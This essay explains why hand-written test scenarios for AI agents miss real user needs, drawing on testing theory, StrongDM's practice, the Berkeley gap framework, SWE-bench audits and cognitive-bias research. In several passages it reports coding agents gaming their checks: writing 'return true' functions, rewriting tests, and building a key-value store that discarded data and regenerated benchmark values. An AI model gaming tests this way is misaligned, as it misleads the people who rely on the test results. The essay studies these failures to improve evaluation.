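# Blind spots in hand-written test scenarios for AI agents

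## Scenario suites, user intent and blind spots

An AI agent is a system that acts on a request over several steps, using tools such as a database, a web browser or a payment service. Companies often write test cases to check whether an agent works before customers use it. Each test case, or *scenario*, describes a user, a situation and a goal, and includes a *pass criterion*, the rule for deciding whether a test run succeeds. Code, a person or a second AI model can apply that rule. A team's *suite* is the full set of scenarios it uses to judge one agent, and a scenario's *author* is the person or AI model that wrote it.

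The suite stands in for *user intent*, which is what users want from the agent, including what they leave unsaid. For example, someone asking for a refund does not specify that the money should go to her own account rather than a stranger's. Scenario writers can include only the parts of user intent that they think of. A *blind spot* is a kind of request, situation or failure that no scenario represents and no pass criterion checks.

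In a hypothetical example, a shop's refund agent handles 10,000 conversations a month and passes all 60 test scenarios written by three members of the product staff. In every scenario, the person asking for the refund is the person who paid. Then a woman writes in about a jumper she was given for her birthday, and the agent politely refuses and offers no help. The shop could not have predicted this from the test results, because no scenario included a customer who hadn't paid for the item.

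What a pass criterion looks like in practice depends on the job. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* there is a sketch of one for nearly the same job, a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less and sent a confirmation, and that the records show a processed refund and a resolved ticket. A second AI model then judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and relied on the shop's actual policy. The check on the records matters because an agent can announce a result that never happened. Anthropic gives the case of a flight-booking agent that tells the customer the flight is booked, where the real test is whether the database holds a reservation. (Anthropic's word for a scenario is "task", and for the thing that applies a pass criterion, "grader". Other teams have their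 own.)

A pass criterion can also be too strict. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem from a public benchmark, found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result than the test's designers had planned, but the test counted this as a failure. Errors like this tend to surface because developers look into failures far more often than passes.

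### Kaner's stories

Scenario testing is older than AI agents. *An Introduction to Scenario Testing* (Kaner, 2003) defines a scenario as a hypothetical story that helps a person think through a complex problem or system, and a scenario test as a test based on such a story. Kaner took the idea from military planning in the 1950s and from corporate planners at Royal Dutch/Shell, who made it popular in the early 1970s.

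His opening example shows how a scenario's story can persuade a team to fix a bug. Testers of a desktop publishing program found a small zone near the upper right corner of the page where nobody could paste a graphic. The programmers thought the bug was too minor and the fix too risky, so the testers found a mother who laid out a Girl Scout newsletter with its logo in that spot. The marketing manager was unmoved because she could shift the logo a little. But he liked to boast that his program could do anything its rival PageMaker could, so the testers dug up a PageMaker brochure with a graphic in the same zone, and the bug was gone a week later.

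Kaner drew five properties of a good scenario test from cases like this. The test tells a story about how somebody uses the program and why. The story is motivating, meaning a stakeholder with influence would push for a fix if the program failed. It is also credible, meaning stakeholders believe that something like it will probably happen. The story is complex, and the test's result is easy to evaluate.

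Two of those five properties depend on the opinions of people with influence over the product. That is sensible if the aim is to get bugs fixed, but it puts a situation nobody in the company has pictured at a disadvantage, because no one is there to find it credible. Kaner's remedy was research among users. He held that the tester's work "need not be exhaustive, just useful", and he warned in 2003 that scenario tests are not designed to cover a program. *Pattern*, his separate write-up of the technique, adds that scenario-driven testing commonly reaches only 30% of the program's lines of code. *Scenario Testing*, a later conference tutorial, allows that a suite might still guarantee high coverage of the *requirements*, though this only helps with requirements somebody has listed.

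### StrongDM's satisfaction score

In February 2026, StrongDM, which sells tools that control access to companies' computer systems, put the word "scenario" to a more demanding use. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) described a team of three engineers there, including himself, whose rules forbid humans to write or review code. AI coding agents do both. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), a programmer who had visited the team in October 2025, traced its way of testing back to Kaner.

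If nobody reads the code, tests are the only check on it, and ordinary tests were not enough. An ordinary test is a short piece of code, usually stored beside the program, that runs part of the program and compares the result with an expected answer. The coding agents soon found that a function consisting only of "return true" passes any narrow test that expects the answer "true". An agent with access to the codebase can also rewrite the test to match faulty code. McCarthy also complained that such tests are too rigid. Much of what his team built contained AI models, and when a model words its answer differently on every run, there is often no single correct output to compare with.

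So the team moved to scenarios, which are stories that follow a user from start to finish and are often stored outside the codebase. Willison stresses that this hides them from the coding agents, and he likens it to hiring an outside testing firm. Chauhan (2026), another of the three engineers, later explained in *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* that an agent writing both the code and the test that grades it will cheat, without malice, because optimisation finds any available loophole.

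An AI judge then reads the runs, and the team replaces the old verdict, all tests green or not, with a fraction that it calls *satisfaction*:

satisfaction = (observed runs that likely satisfy the user) ÷ (all observed runs through all the scenarios)

If twenty scenarios are run ten times each and the judge approves 190 of the 200 runs, satisfaction is 0.95. For a system that behaves a little differently each time, this is a better measure than a single pass or fail because it can reflect a scenario that works seven times out of ten. But it counts only runs of scenarios that somebody wrote. No scenario covers the woman with the jumper, so the shop's agent could fail every gift recipient it meets and still score a perfect 1.

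McCarthy defines satisfaction but gives no satisfaction figure for any product, no threshold for release, and no measurement of how often the AI judge agrees with real users. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* adds the objection that an AI builder and an AI judge may share blind spots.

The role of the scenarios is a bigger difference from Kaner than the AI judge. Kaner used scenarios mainly to explore a product, advised testers to vary them instead of repeating them, and left routine re-checking to simpler tests. At StrongDM the scenarios decide when the work is done. According to *The Principles*, the coding loop runs until the held-out scenarios pass and stay passing. A held-out scenario is one that the team keeps from the agent and its developers until the final test or, in this case, from the coding agents. When Kaner's testers missed a situation,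 other tests and human reviewers could still catch the bug. A team that treats the suite as its definition of "finished" has far fewer other checks to catch what the suite misses. Chauhan seems to accept this, writing that if a change passes the tests but breaks the behaviour, "your scenario is too weak".

### From what people want to what they get

A scenario can be too weak in more than one way. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) offer a way to tell these faults apart in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a UC Berkeley paper from September. They follow a product from the wish behind it to its use in the world.

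People start with an intent, *I*. Somebody writes part of it down as requirements, *R*. Somebody also settles, often without noticing, on an environment model, *M*: the conditions under which the product will supposedly run, such as the inputs it will receive, the load, and the outside services it depends on. Developers or coding agents then produce an implementation, *P*, and an evaluator, *E*, checks it. They revise *P* until

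*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass

and after that *P* goes out into the real world, *W*. The equation contains neither *I* nor *W*. A pass is a statement about the written requirements under the assumed conditions, while users live with the real conditions and judge by what they wanted.

Krentsel and colleagues mean their scheme for software that coding agents write, but it also fits a suite that tests an agent. In that case, *P* is the agent, including its prompts and tools. The user and situation described in each scenario supply part of *M*, and the scenario's pass criterion supplies part of *R*.

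The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want (*I*) and what somebody wrote down (*R*). Sometimes the writer leaves something out, as when an instruction to "put and get values" omits that the values should survive a crash. Sometimes the words are ambiguous, as when "prioritize VIP traffic" means one thing to the networking team and another to billing. Two requirements can conflict with no rule for which takes precedence, and a requirement can become outdated when products or regulations change. Some intent forms only after the requirements are written. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a manager who realises only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund that large refunds need human approval.

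The *environment gap* is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing (*M*) and those in real use (*W*). Krentsel and colleagues call it the "model gap", an awkward name in a field where "model" nearly always means an AI model. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) makes a good comparison with older engineering: trained nurses alone cannot adequately test a medical device that patients will use.

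StrongDM's own set-up has a small environment gap. Its team built replicas of Slack, Jira, Okta and several Google services so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without disrupting the real ones. McCarthy counts the absence of rate limits (caps on how many requests a service will accept) among the advantages, but Krentsel and colleagues list a stand-in service that ignores rate limits as an example of such a gap. A product that floods Slack with requests could do well against the replica and fail against Slack. The replicas are probably still worth having, since they allow tests that would be dangerous on live services.

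The remaining gap is the *evaluation gap*, where a test fails to enforce a written requirement under conditions that the test was supposed to include. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark on which coding agents repair real bugs from open-source projects, has this gap. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit in which 7.8% of the patches that the benchmark had counted as correct failed the developers' own tests. Human testers have long had a similar problem. According to an IBM figure that Kaner cites, tests had already exposed 35% of the bugs later found in the field, but the testers had not recognised them.

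Any of the three gaps can produce a *false acceptance*, in which an agent passes but would fail users under some real condition. The evaluation gap can in principle be closed, for example by a formal proof covering every case that *R* and *M* allow. But nobody can in general certify that the requirement and environment gaps are closed, because the world is open and changing.

### The store that stopped storing

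The requirement and environment gaps are easiest to see in a case where both occurred together. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write key-value stores from scratch, each tuned to a particular workload, and scored the stores on speed. A key-value store is one of the simplest kinds of database: a program saves a value under a name, the key, and later uses that name to retrieve it. One run made no progress for about twelve rounds, then throughput, the number of requests served per second, jumped roughly sixfold. The correctness check, which compared the data coming out with the data that had gone in, still passed.

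A human reviewer thought the gain suspicious, read the code, and found a pseudo-random number generator in the part that answers read requests. The benchmark computed each value from the key and a small starting number called a seed, instead of using real data, and the coding agent had copied that computation into the store. For each key, the store kept a 16-byte seed, discarded the value, and recomputed it whenever a read request arrived. Lorica describes this as an agent that had stopped storing data. Strictly, it had stopped storing the values, though the effect is the same for anyone who owns them.

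One sample specification in the paper, not necessarily the one behind this run, shows why this helped so much. It has 250 million keys with 100-byte values and a memory budget of 8 GB. The values alone would take up 25 GB and spill onto disk, while the seeds take up 4 GB and fit in memory, where access is far faster.

The requirement gap is that nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply. Few people would think to write this, and Krentsel and colleagues, some of whom ran the original experiment, admit that they had not. The environment gap is that the tests used predictable values, whereas real data, such as a customer's address or photograph, is unpredictable.

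The repairs are also separate. If the team had only added the missing sentence to the requirements, the comparison of data in and data out would still have passed, because the fake store returns the right data when values are predictable. Switching only to unpredictable values would have exposed this trick, but the rule would still be unwritten, and the next shortcut around it might not depend on predictable values. Krentsel and colleagues recommend both changes.

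In a milder case from the same project, which involved no trick, Liu and colleagues specified an "8 GB memory budget", and the coding agent built a store that used 8.0 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the test starting. The human author had assumed that any reasonable design would leave some headroom. Once the specification included a field for headroom, the same agent left about 15% free. The test caught this omission because the store crashed, whereas an agent that politely refuses a gift recipient causes no crash.

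The shop's refund agent has the same kinds of gaps as the fake store, but it failed in a different way. The coding agent was searching for speed under heavy pressure and found an exploit, which researchers call reward hacking. The refund agent treated a gift recipient like anyone else who did not pay, without exploiting anything, and no test had included such a person. The environment gap is that the tests contain only buyers, while real shops also deal with people who received their products as gifts. The requirement gap is that the shop never wrote down what a gift recipient should get, such as an exchange, store credit, or at least an explanation of what the buyer could do for them.

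As with the store, a partial repair does not work; the product staff need to change both the refund policy and the suite. If they added a scenario with a gift recipient but took the pass criterion from the existing rule, that refunds go only to the person who paid, the polite refusal would pass and the shop would have 61 passes instead of 60. If they wrote a generous gift policy but left the suite unchanged, no run would show whether the agent follows it.

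## What passing every scenario proves

The refund agent's 60 passes showed that it met the pass criterion in 60 situations the product staff had imagined. But the staff wanted to know how it would handle the 10,000 real conversations a month. Programmers have argued for more than fifty years about whether passing every test can support any conclusion about untested cases, and most of what they worked out also applies to agents.

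### Dijkstra's multiplier

The most famous answer is that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, presents this as a corollary of an argument that people who quote him usually leave out. His university had installed a computer with a circuit that, according to the documentation, could multiply any two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such pairs, roughly 18 quadrillion, and each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years.

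The machine would perform almost none of those multiplications in its lifetime. Dijkstra argued that its users still needed every one to be right, because nobody could know in advance which few they would ask for. Testing a sample could miss whole classes of critical cases. He proposed reasoning from the circuit's internal structure instead of treating it as a sealed box. In *Structured programming* he concluded that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text.

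An agent is even harder to check. Nobody can list every message a customer might write, so trying them all isn't a well-defined task, and nobody can yet read the billions of numbers inside a language model the way an engineer reads a circuit diagram. But the shop's standard is lower than Dijkstra's. It can tolerate a few mishandled conversations if it knows roughly how many to expect, and it can estimate that rate by sampling, provided the sample is fair.

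### A test that would prove correctness

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved a theorem that seems to contradict Dijkstra: properly structured tests can demonstrate that a program has no errors. The theorem concerns the rule by which a tester picks a set of tests, such as "execute every statement at least once". The rule must have two properties, which Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, define roughly as follows:

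- *Reliability*: if the program passes one test set that the rule allows, it passes every test set that the rule allows.
- *Validity*: if the program has an error, at least one test set that the rule allows would expose it.

Suppose a program passes one test set chosen by a rule that is both reliable and valid. Because the rule is reliable, the program would pass every set the rule allows. Because the rule is valid, at least one of those sets would expose an error if the program had one. The program passes them all, so it has no error.

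It is hard to know whether a rule has both properties. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that executing every statement, or even every path, is usually not enough. According to Zhu and colleagues, Howden showed in 1976 that no computable rule meets both requirements, and Weyuker and Ostrand added in 1980 that for any given program a rule always has at least one of them. Having only one is little reassurance. If no test set that the rule allows can expose the program's errors, the program passes every such set, and the results are perfectly consistent even though the errors remain.

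A shop could easily write several test suites that share a blind spot. Its rule might be to write one scenario for each clause of its refund policy, and the policy might mention only buyers. Three staff members could each write a suite independently, and the agent could pass all three. The agreement would look like confirmation, but every suite written by that rule would omit gift recipients.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe a similar problem with coding agents that write both a program and its tests. If the agent misreads the specification, the same mistake can shape both, so the tests pass even though the program is wrong. An agent that reads the specification correctly still tests only what it thought of. In their experiment, the agent's programs were correct, but its tests caught fewer of the 46 planted faults than tests written by a second agent working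 from a fresh context. A later change that introduced one of the missed faults would have passed the first agent's tests.

### The arithmetic of a perfect score

Since no usable rule guarantees correctness, the shop has to settle for a failure rate. Let *c* be the covered share, the fraction of real requests that resemble at least one scenario. Then

overall failure rate = *c* × (failure rate on covered requests) + (1 − *c*) × (failure rate on uncovered requests)

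Measuring *c* means comparing the suite with real requests. For now, suppose the shop has done that and found *c* = 0.85.

Take the covered requests first. Suppose the agent fails a fraction *f* of them, and suppose the 60 scenarios were independent random draws from them. Each run passes with probability 1 − *f*, so all 60 pass with probability (1 − *f*)⁶⁰. The larger *f* is, the less likely a clean sheet becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any *f* that would produce a clean sheet less than 5% of the time, which puts the upper limit at the value where

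(1 − *f*)⁶⁰ = 0.05

The solution is *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%.

There is a shortcut for any number of tests *n*. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so *nf* ≈ 3 and

*f* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged it on fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. They recommend it for *n* above 30. With 60 scenarios, it gives a limit of 5%, close to the exact figure. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

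Running each of the 60 scenarios ten times shows how consistently the agent handles those situations, and StrongDM's satisfaction score is useful for measuring this. But the 600 runs still cover only 60 situations, so they don't count as 600 draws.

A more serious problem is that hand-written scenarios are not a random sample, even of the requests they cover. If their messages are tidier than the ones customers write, the true failure rate on covered requests could be well above 4.9%. If they favour awkward cases, it could be lower. The staff have probably also kept adjusting the agent until it passed, which is why some teams hold scenarios back. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, remark that once programmers have corrected the faults a set of tests was built to find, there is no reason to think those tests have any further significance. The shop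 could have claimed 4.9% from a properly drawn sample of the same size, but not from this suite.

As for the uncovered requests, nothing in the 60 runs bears on them, and the only safe upper limit is 100%. Even granting the 4.9%, the overall limit is

0.85 × 4.9% + 0.15 × 100% ≈ 19%

Most of the overall limit comes from the uncovered requests, so on these numbers, covering more kinds of request lowers it far more than adding scenarios of the same kinds. If the staff wrote 600 scenarios of the same kinds as before and the agent passed them all, the limit would fall only to about 15.4%, and no number of such scenarios could bring it below 15%. If the agent instead passed 60 scenarios spread over enough kinds of request to raise *c* to 0.95, the limit would fall to 9.6%.

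The agent might handle the uncovered requests well, so its actual failure rate could be lower than the upper limit. But an agent with a perfect score can still do a good deal of harm. If it never fails a covered request but fails 60% of the uncovered 15%, its overall failure rate is 0.15 × 60% = 9%. In the shop, that is 900 failed conversations a month, and the staff would still see 60 out of 60 every time they ran the suite.

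### Looking for failures and gaining confidence

A random sample of the shop's real conversations would have told a different story. If a program fails at an overall rate *θ*, the chance that *n* independent tests reveal at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *θ*)ⁿ

as long as the tester draws them from what Hamlet and Taylor call the operational distribution, meaning requests in the proportions in which users really make them. With *θ* = 9% and *n* = 60 this comes to 99.7%. Staff who pulled 60 real conversations at random, and judged each one correctly, would almost certainly have found a failure and would have expected five or six.

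Hamlet and Taylor distinguish testing to find failures, for which peculiar inputs are the right choice, from testing to gain confidence in daily performance, which requires tests that mimic daily use. They criticize *partition testing*, in which the tester divides all possible inputs into classes and tries one or a few from each, much as someone writing a test suite divides requests into kinds and writes a scenario for each. This works perfectly only if the inputs in each class all succeed or all fail. In the class "customer returns an unworn jumper within two weeks", an agent might succeed when the customer is the buyer and fail when the customer is not.

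Partition testing did surprisingly badly in Hamlet and Taylor's simulations. When they varied the settings of an earlier model, purely random testing was always at least 80% as effective at finding a failure. In their own models, partition testing had an advantage only because it tested more heavily where failures could occur, so it helps most when the tester already knows where to look. They add that if the right classes of input are the ones that contain the unknown faults, then those classes are unknown too, which comes close to defining a blind spot.

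Hand-written scenarios are still useful for finding failures that somebody already fears, even though they are a poor way to estimate how often the agent fails. Hamlet and Taylor call partition testing essential to software development, and the only way to look for catastrophic failures so rare that they would otherwise be found too late. Suppose a fraudster talks the agent into a large refund once in every 50,000 conversations. A random sample of 60 conversations would almost certainly miss this, but an author who has thought of it can write the scenario in five minutes.

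### Why nobody can certify the gaps closed

Krentsel and colleagues argue that, in general, nobody could show that a team had raised *c* to 1. Reaching 1 would mean that the scenarios represented every kind of request and the pass criteria captured everything users want, leaving no requests uncovered.

To certify that the requirement gap is closed, someone would have to show that in every relevant real situation, the written requirements allow exactly the behaviour the responsible people would accept. Krentsel and colleagues give three reasons why it is not feasible to show this by recording those people's verdict on everything the system might do.

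Part of what people want is tacit, and they can often judge a concrete case more easily than they can state the rule behind it. A shop manager who reads the polite refusal sent to the woman with the jumper may know at once that it was wrong, without ever having thought of a rule about gifts. People are also unaware of some gaps in their knowledge, and their wishes change as they watch the system work and run into trade-offs they had never considered. There are also too many situations to judge. Describing every condition that could affect whether a behaviour is acceptable would take a complete account of the relevant world, so it would also require closing the environment gap.

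A possible shortcut is to replace the people with something that predicts their verdicts, such as an AI judge trained on past decisions. Krentsel and colleagues object that past decisions leave too much undetermined. Two predictors can match every recorded verdict and still disagree about the next unfamiliar case. If all the recorded cases involved buyers, we couldn't tell from a judge's perfect record how it would rule on a gift.

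They argue that the environment gap remains because studying a list of assumed conditions cannot reveal what it leaves out, and a longer list has the same problem. Testing in the real world would avoid the need for a list, but large outages and security breaches are too costly or dangerous to stage, and some conditions do not exist yet. The world also changes, partly in response to the product. If customers learned that a refund agent never asks questions about orders under £20, it would soon receive many more refund claims for those orders.

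The argument that nobody can certify a suite as complete is persuasive, but it does not follow that the gaps are large. A suite might happen to represent everything that matters, even though its owners could not prove it. The three reasons are also not fully independent, because the impossibility of judging every situation rests largely on the argument about the environment. The points about tacit and changing wishes are claims about people, and they are much more convincing for a refund policy than for a task that somebody can define completely.

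### The 8-bit adder

Krentsel and colleagues give such a task as their own exception. An 8-bit adder is a circuit that takes two whole numbers *x* and *y*, each from 0 to 255, and should output (*x* + *y*) mod 256, the ordinary sum except that it starts again from 0 after 255. Suppose this is all anyone wants from it and it obeys the fixed rules of Boolean logic.

Every step of the non-closure argument now fails, so both gaps can be certified closed. The formula is the whole intent, so no part of it is tacit, and the example rules out any later change of mind. There are only 256 × 256 = 65,536 situations, so anyone can list them all. The assumed conditions leave nothing out, because the claim concerns only those inputs and rules.

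Even Dijkstra's remark doesn't hold for the adder. At the speed of his university's machine, testing all 65,536 pairs would take a second or two, and passing them all would prove the circuit correct. Hillel Wayne's *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra knew about such cases and discussed them in the same essay. The 27-bit multiplier also has a one-line requirement and a finite list of inputs, but the list is too long to test exhaustively. A complete definition of the task therefore closes the requirement and environment gaps, but closing the evaluation gap still takes either a list of cases short enough to test in full or a proof.

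The exception covers one property of the adder. Covering its speed, power consumption or heat tolerance as well means extending the requirements and the assumed conditions, and each extension can bring new gaps. Because boundedness belongs to individual claims, some claims about a complicated product can still be bounded. "No refund exceeds the amount recorded for the order" is close to bounded, while "The agent treats customers properly" is far from it. A few lines of code in the payment tool can enforce the refund rule whatever the customer writes and whatever the language model replies. A team that moves such rules out of its scenarios and into its tools no longer has to rely on a sample of cases to check them. A small gap remains because the recorded amount might be wrong.

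Krentsel and colleagues note that when a team is only making an existing program faster, it can use the old version as the standard for correct behaviour instead of writing one out. A shop replacing one refund agent with another can similarly compare the new agent with the old one. But the comparison covers only the inputs that somebody tries. If no test stores a 4 MB value, nobody has checked how the new version handles one. The old version may also have faults, and a shop that faithfully copied its first agent would keep turning away people returning gifts.

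### What a formal proof adds

A formal proof can close the evaluation gap for both the adder and the multiplier because it covers every permitted case without testing each one. This requires a sound proof system and a correct proof checker. Krentsel and colleagues cite work at Amazon Web Services and the seL4 and IronFleet projects as examples of such proofs for real systems.

Proofs also help indirectly with the other gaps. Writing a requirement in formal language means stating assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden, and the work can produce a counterexample that exposes an omission.

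However, a proof covers only the requirements and conditions it starts from. For example, somebody could prove that the key-value store that had stopped storing values always returns the right data, as long as the proof assumes that the only values are the benchmark's predictable ones. Krentsel and colleagues warn that a sound proof from a misstated requirement "certifies the wrong thing, persuasively". Even in pure mathematics, where the assumed world and the real one are the same, people can formalize an informal conjecture incorrectly and then prove the wrong statement.

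Most of what a shop wants from its agent has no formal statement. For example, a human or AI judge has to decide whether the agent "explains the outcome clearly." The payment limit is a much better candidate for a proof because it concerns ordinary code.

### Patches that passed

Coding agents provide unusually good evidence about what a pass proves, because reviewers can inspect the code that passed. The most closely studied benchmark is SWE-bench Verified. Its 500 tasks come from issues that people filed with 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A coding agent submits a patch, which passes if it satisfies the tests attached to the task. Since every task began as a real request, audits of these patches mostly help estimate the failure rate for the kinds of request a suite covers, and they give no information about the kinds it leaves out.

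A 2025 audit by Wang, Pradel and Liu found that 7.8% of supposedly correct patches failed the developers' own tests. If the shop's pass criteria were as lenient as the benchmark's tests, so that the agent mishandled 7.8% of covered requests undetected, about 660 more conversations would fail each month, on top of the 900 among uncovered requests, and the score would still be 60 out of 60.

OpenAI, which published the benchmark in August 2024, stopped using it partly because some of its tests made the opposite error and rejected working solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended in February that others move to SWE-bench Pro. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It reviewed the tasks that models often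 failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that in 35.5% of the audited tasks the tests relied on specific function names that the prompt did not mention, and in 18.8% they checked for unrelated features. OpenAI also complained that models had trained on the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini could all reproduce exact fixes. Some passes are therefore very hard to interpret, because an agent that uses a function name it was never given has either guessed it or remembered the solution.

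Whale Alert also reports that models scoring around 70% on SWE-bench Verified scored about 23% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro. The tasks also differ, so we can't attribute the whole drop to memorization. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that issues and proposed changes in open-source projects come out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, the people who run a project and decide what goes into it. The strict tests that accompany a change were written to check that change, not to judge every possible solution. Using them to judge other solutions is a mistake, and a scenario author repeats it by basing a pass criterion on one ideal reply.

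### Would the maintainers merge it?

Even an accurate set of tests covers only part of what maintainers want. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers review 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed code changes that are merged if accepted. The PRs were for three SWE-bench projects, which The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* identifies as scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest.

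Maintainers may reject even good human patches, so the researchers included human-written patches as a baseline and adjusted for this inconsistency. After the adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests. According to daily.dev's summary of the study, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated score. The result varied by model, and LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* gives a range of half to two-thirds rejected.

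The maintainers rejected passing patches for mixed reasons, so not all of those passes were false acceptances in the sense of code that fails its users. Some patches did not do their basic job and others broke unrelated code, and tests ought to catch both. Others were poor code, which may work today but make the project harder to maintain. That is closer to a requirement gap, since the maintainers cared about quality and the tests did not measure it. An equivalent for a shop would be a correct refund after a conversation so tiresome that the customer never comes back.

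METR notes that the result does not show a fundamental limit on what these agents can do, because they had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments from the maintainer and try again. The patches also came from agents released between mid-2024 and the second half of 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

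## Choosing who writes the scenarios

The requests a suite misses depend on who wrote it. The three product staff members who wrote the shop's scenarios were careful and knew the refund policy well. Psychologists have described several habits of mind that could still lead careful people to leave out the same things, though the evidence is much better for some habits than for others.

### Testing what should work

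The best-known demonstration is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers to discover the rule, and he would say whether each set fitted. Most people guessed something like "increasing by 2" and then tried sets that fitted the guess, such as 6, 8, 10. He said yes every time, and they grew confident. But the rule was only "increasing numbers", so they could discover their mistake only by trying a set that didn't fit their guess, such as 2, 4, 7.

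In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) call this habit of mostly examining cases expected to have the property of interest a *positive test strategy*. They defend it as a good rule of thumb in many situations. If Wason's rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the guess "increasing by 2" would have been too broad instead of too narrow, and only a positive test such as 1, 3, 5 could have exposed the error.

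The product staff happened to be in the same situation as the participants in Wason's original experiment. They assumed, probably without noticing, that everyone who needs help with a refund is a buyer, but the group also includes people who received gifts. Every scenario about a buyer fits both the assumption and the truth, so even 60 of them could not reveal the mistake. Those scenarios could still find failures in how the agent treats buyers.

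Software testers behave much like Wason's volunteers. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which testers tended to try only what the specification described the program as doing. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 2005) found about four tests designed to show that the program works for every one that challenges it. More expertise and a fuller specification reduced the bias without removing it. *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994) asked testers to think aloud and concluded that they take their hypotheses from the specification. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one and tested against it. A shop that gives its scenario writers the refund policy will probably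 get scenarios that restate the policy.

Encouraging people to test beyond the specification, or giving them more time, may not help much. In 2015, master's students at the University of Oulu designed test cases for a music app after lectures that urged them to test behaviour the specification did not mention. The researchers counted 18 possible tests of specified behaviour and 50 of unspecified behaviour. All 42 students in the final analysis covered a larger share of the 18 than of the 50, and the half who had an hour showed no less bias than the half who had 30 minutes. Most had under six months of testing experience, so professionals might do better. Still, the researchers had thought of only 37 of the 50 unspecified tests themselves, and they added the other 13 after finding them in the students' work.

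A small change of wording did help people solve Wason's puzzle. In a 1980 experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, the experimenters labelled each set of numbers either DAX or MED instead of answering yes or no. People still proposed examples of whatever they had in mind, but they were now thinking about two rules and tried examples of both, and far more of them solved the puzzle. A shop could copy this by giving the category "people who did not pay" its own author, instead of hoping that someone writing about buyers will also cover them, though somebody would first have to think of the category.

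### Assuming that others are like oneself

An author also has to guess what users want, and the easiest guess is what the author would want. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave each of 320 students one of four short stories that ended in a choice between two actions. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each action and then said which they would choose themselves. Those who chose the first action estimated, on average, that 65.7% of their peers would do the same, while those who chose the second estimated that 48.5% would choose the first.

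This finding has held up well. Klein and colleagues repeated two of the stories with more than 7,000 people each in *Many Labs 2*, a project that failed to reproduce several other published effects. The two estimates were 69% and 43% for a story set in a supermarket, and 72% and 49% for one about a traffic ticket. Both gaps are wider than the original average.

The participants in the published experiments may not have been making a mistake, since someone who knows nothing else about her peers is right to treat herself as a little evidence about them. That justification is weak for a scenario author, who could ask some users. An employee who would phone her aunt for the receipt may not imagine a customer who can't, or who would be too embarrassed to, and so never writes that scenario. Applying the experiments to scenario writing is a guess, because the participants were estimating other people's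 choices, not writing tests.

The evidence is weaker for the *curse of knowledge*, the idea that people who know something struggle to imagine not knowing it. People often cite it as the reason for bringing newcomers into a test team. In a 2007 experiment, Susan Birch and Paul Bloom told adults about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin and rearranges the containers. Participants then estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. Those who knew that the violin was now in the red container, which stood where the blue one had been, gave red a 34% chance, compared with 23% among those who knew only that the violin had moved.

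Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran the experiment seven more times with larger groups. The first attempt found no effect. Across all seven, the effect was 0.20 standard deviations, less than half the original 0.47. In the largest, with about 300 people in each group, the estimates were 22% and 17%. Another researcher's attempt also failed to replicate the effect, according to FORRT's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications.

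The violin story is a narrow test. Somebody could pass it easily and still forget that customers do not know where to find an order number, but I would not expect anyone to choose scenario writers based on it. Staff also cannot write down a confusion they have never had or seen, which is a simpler reason to include newcomers and does not depend on any bias.

### The people who knew about jaywalkers

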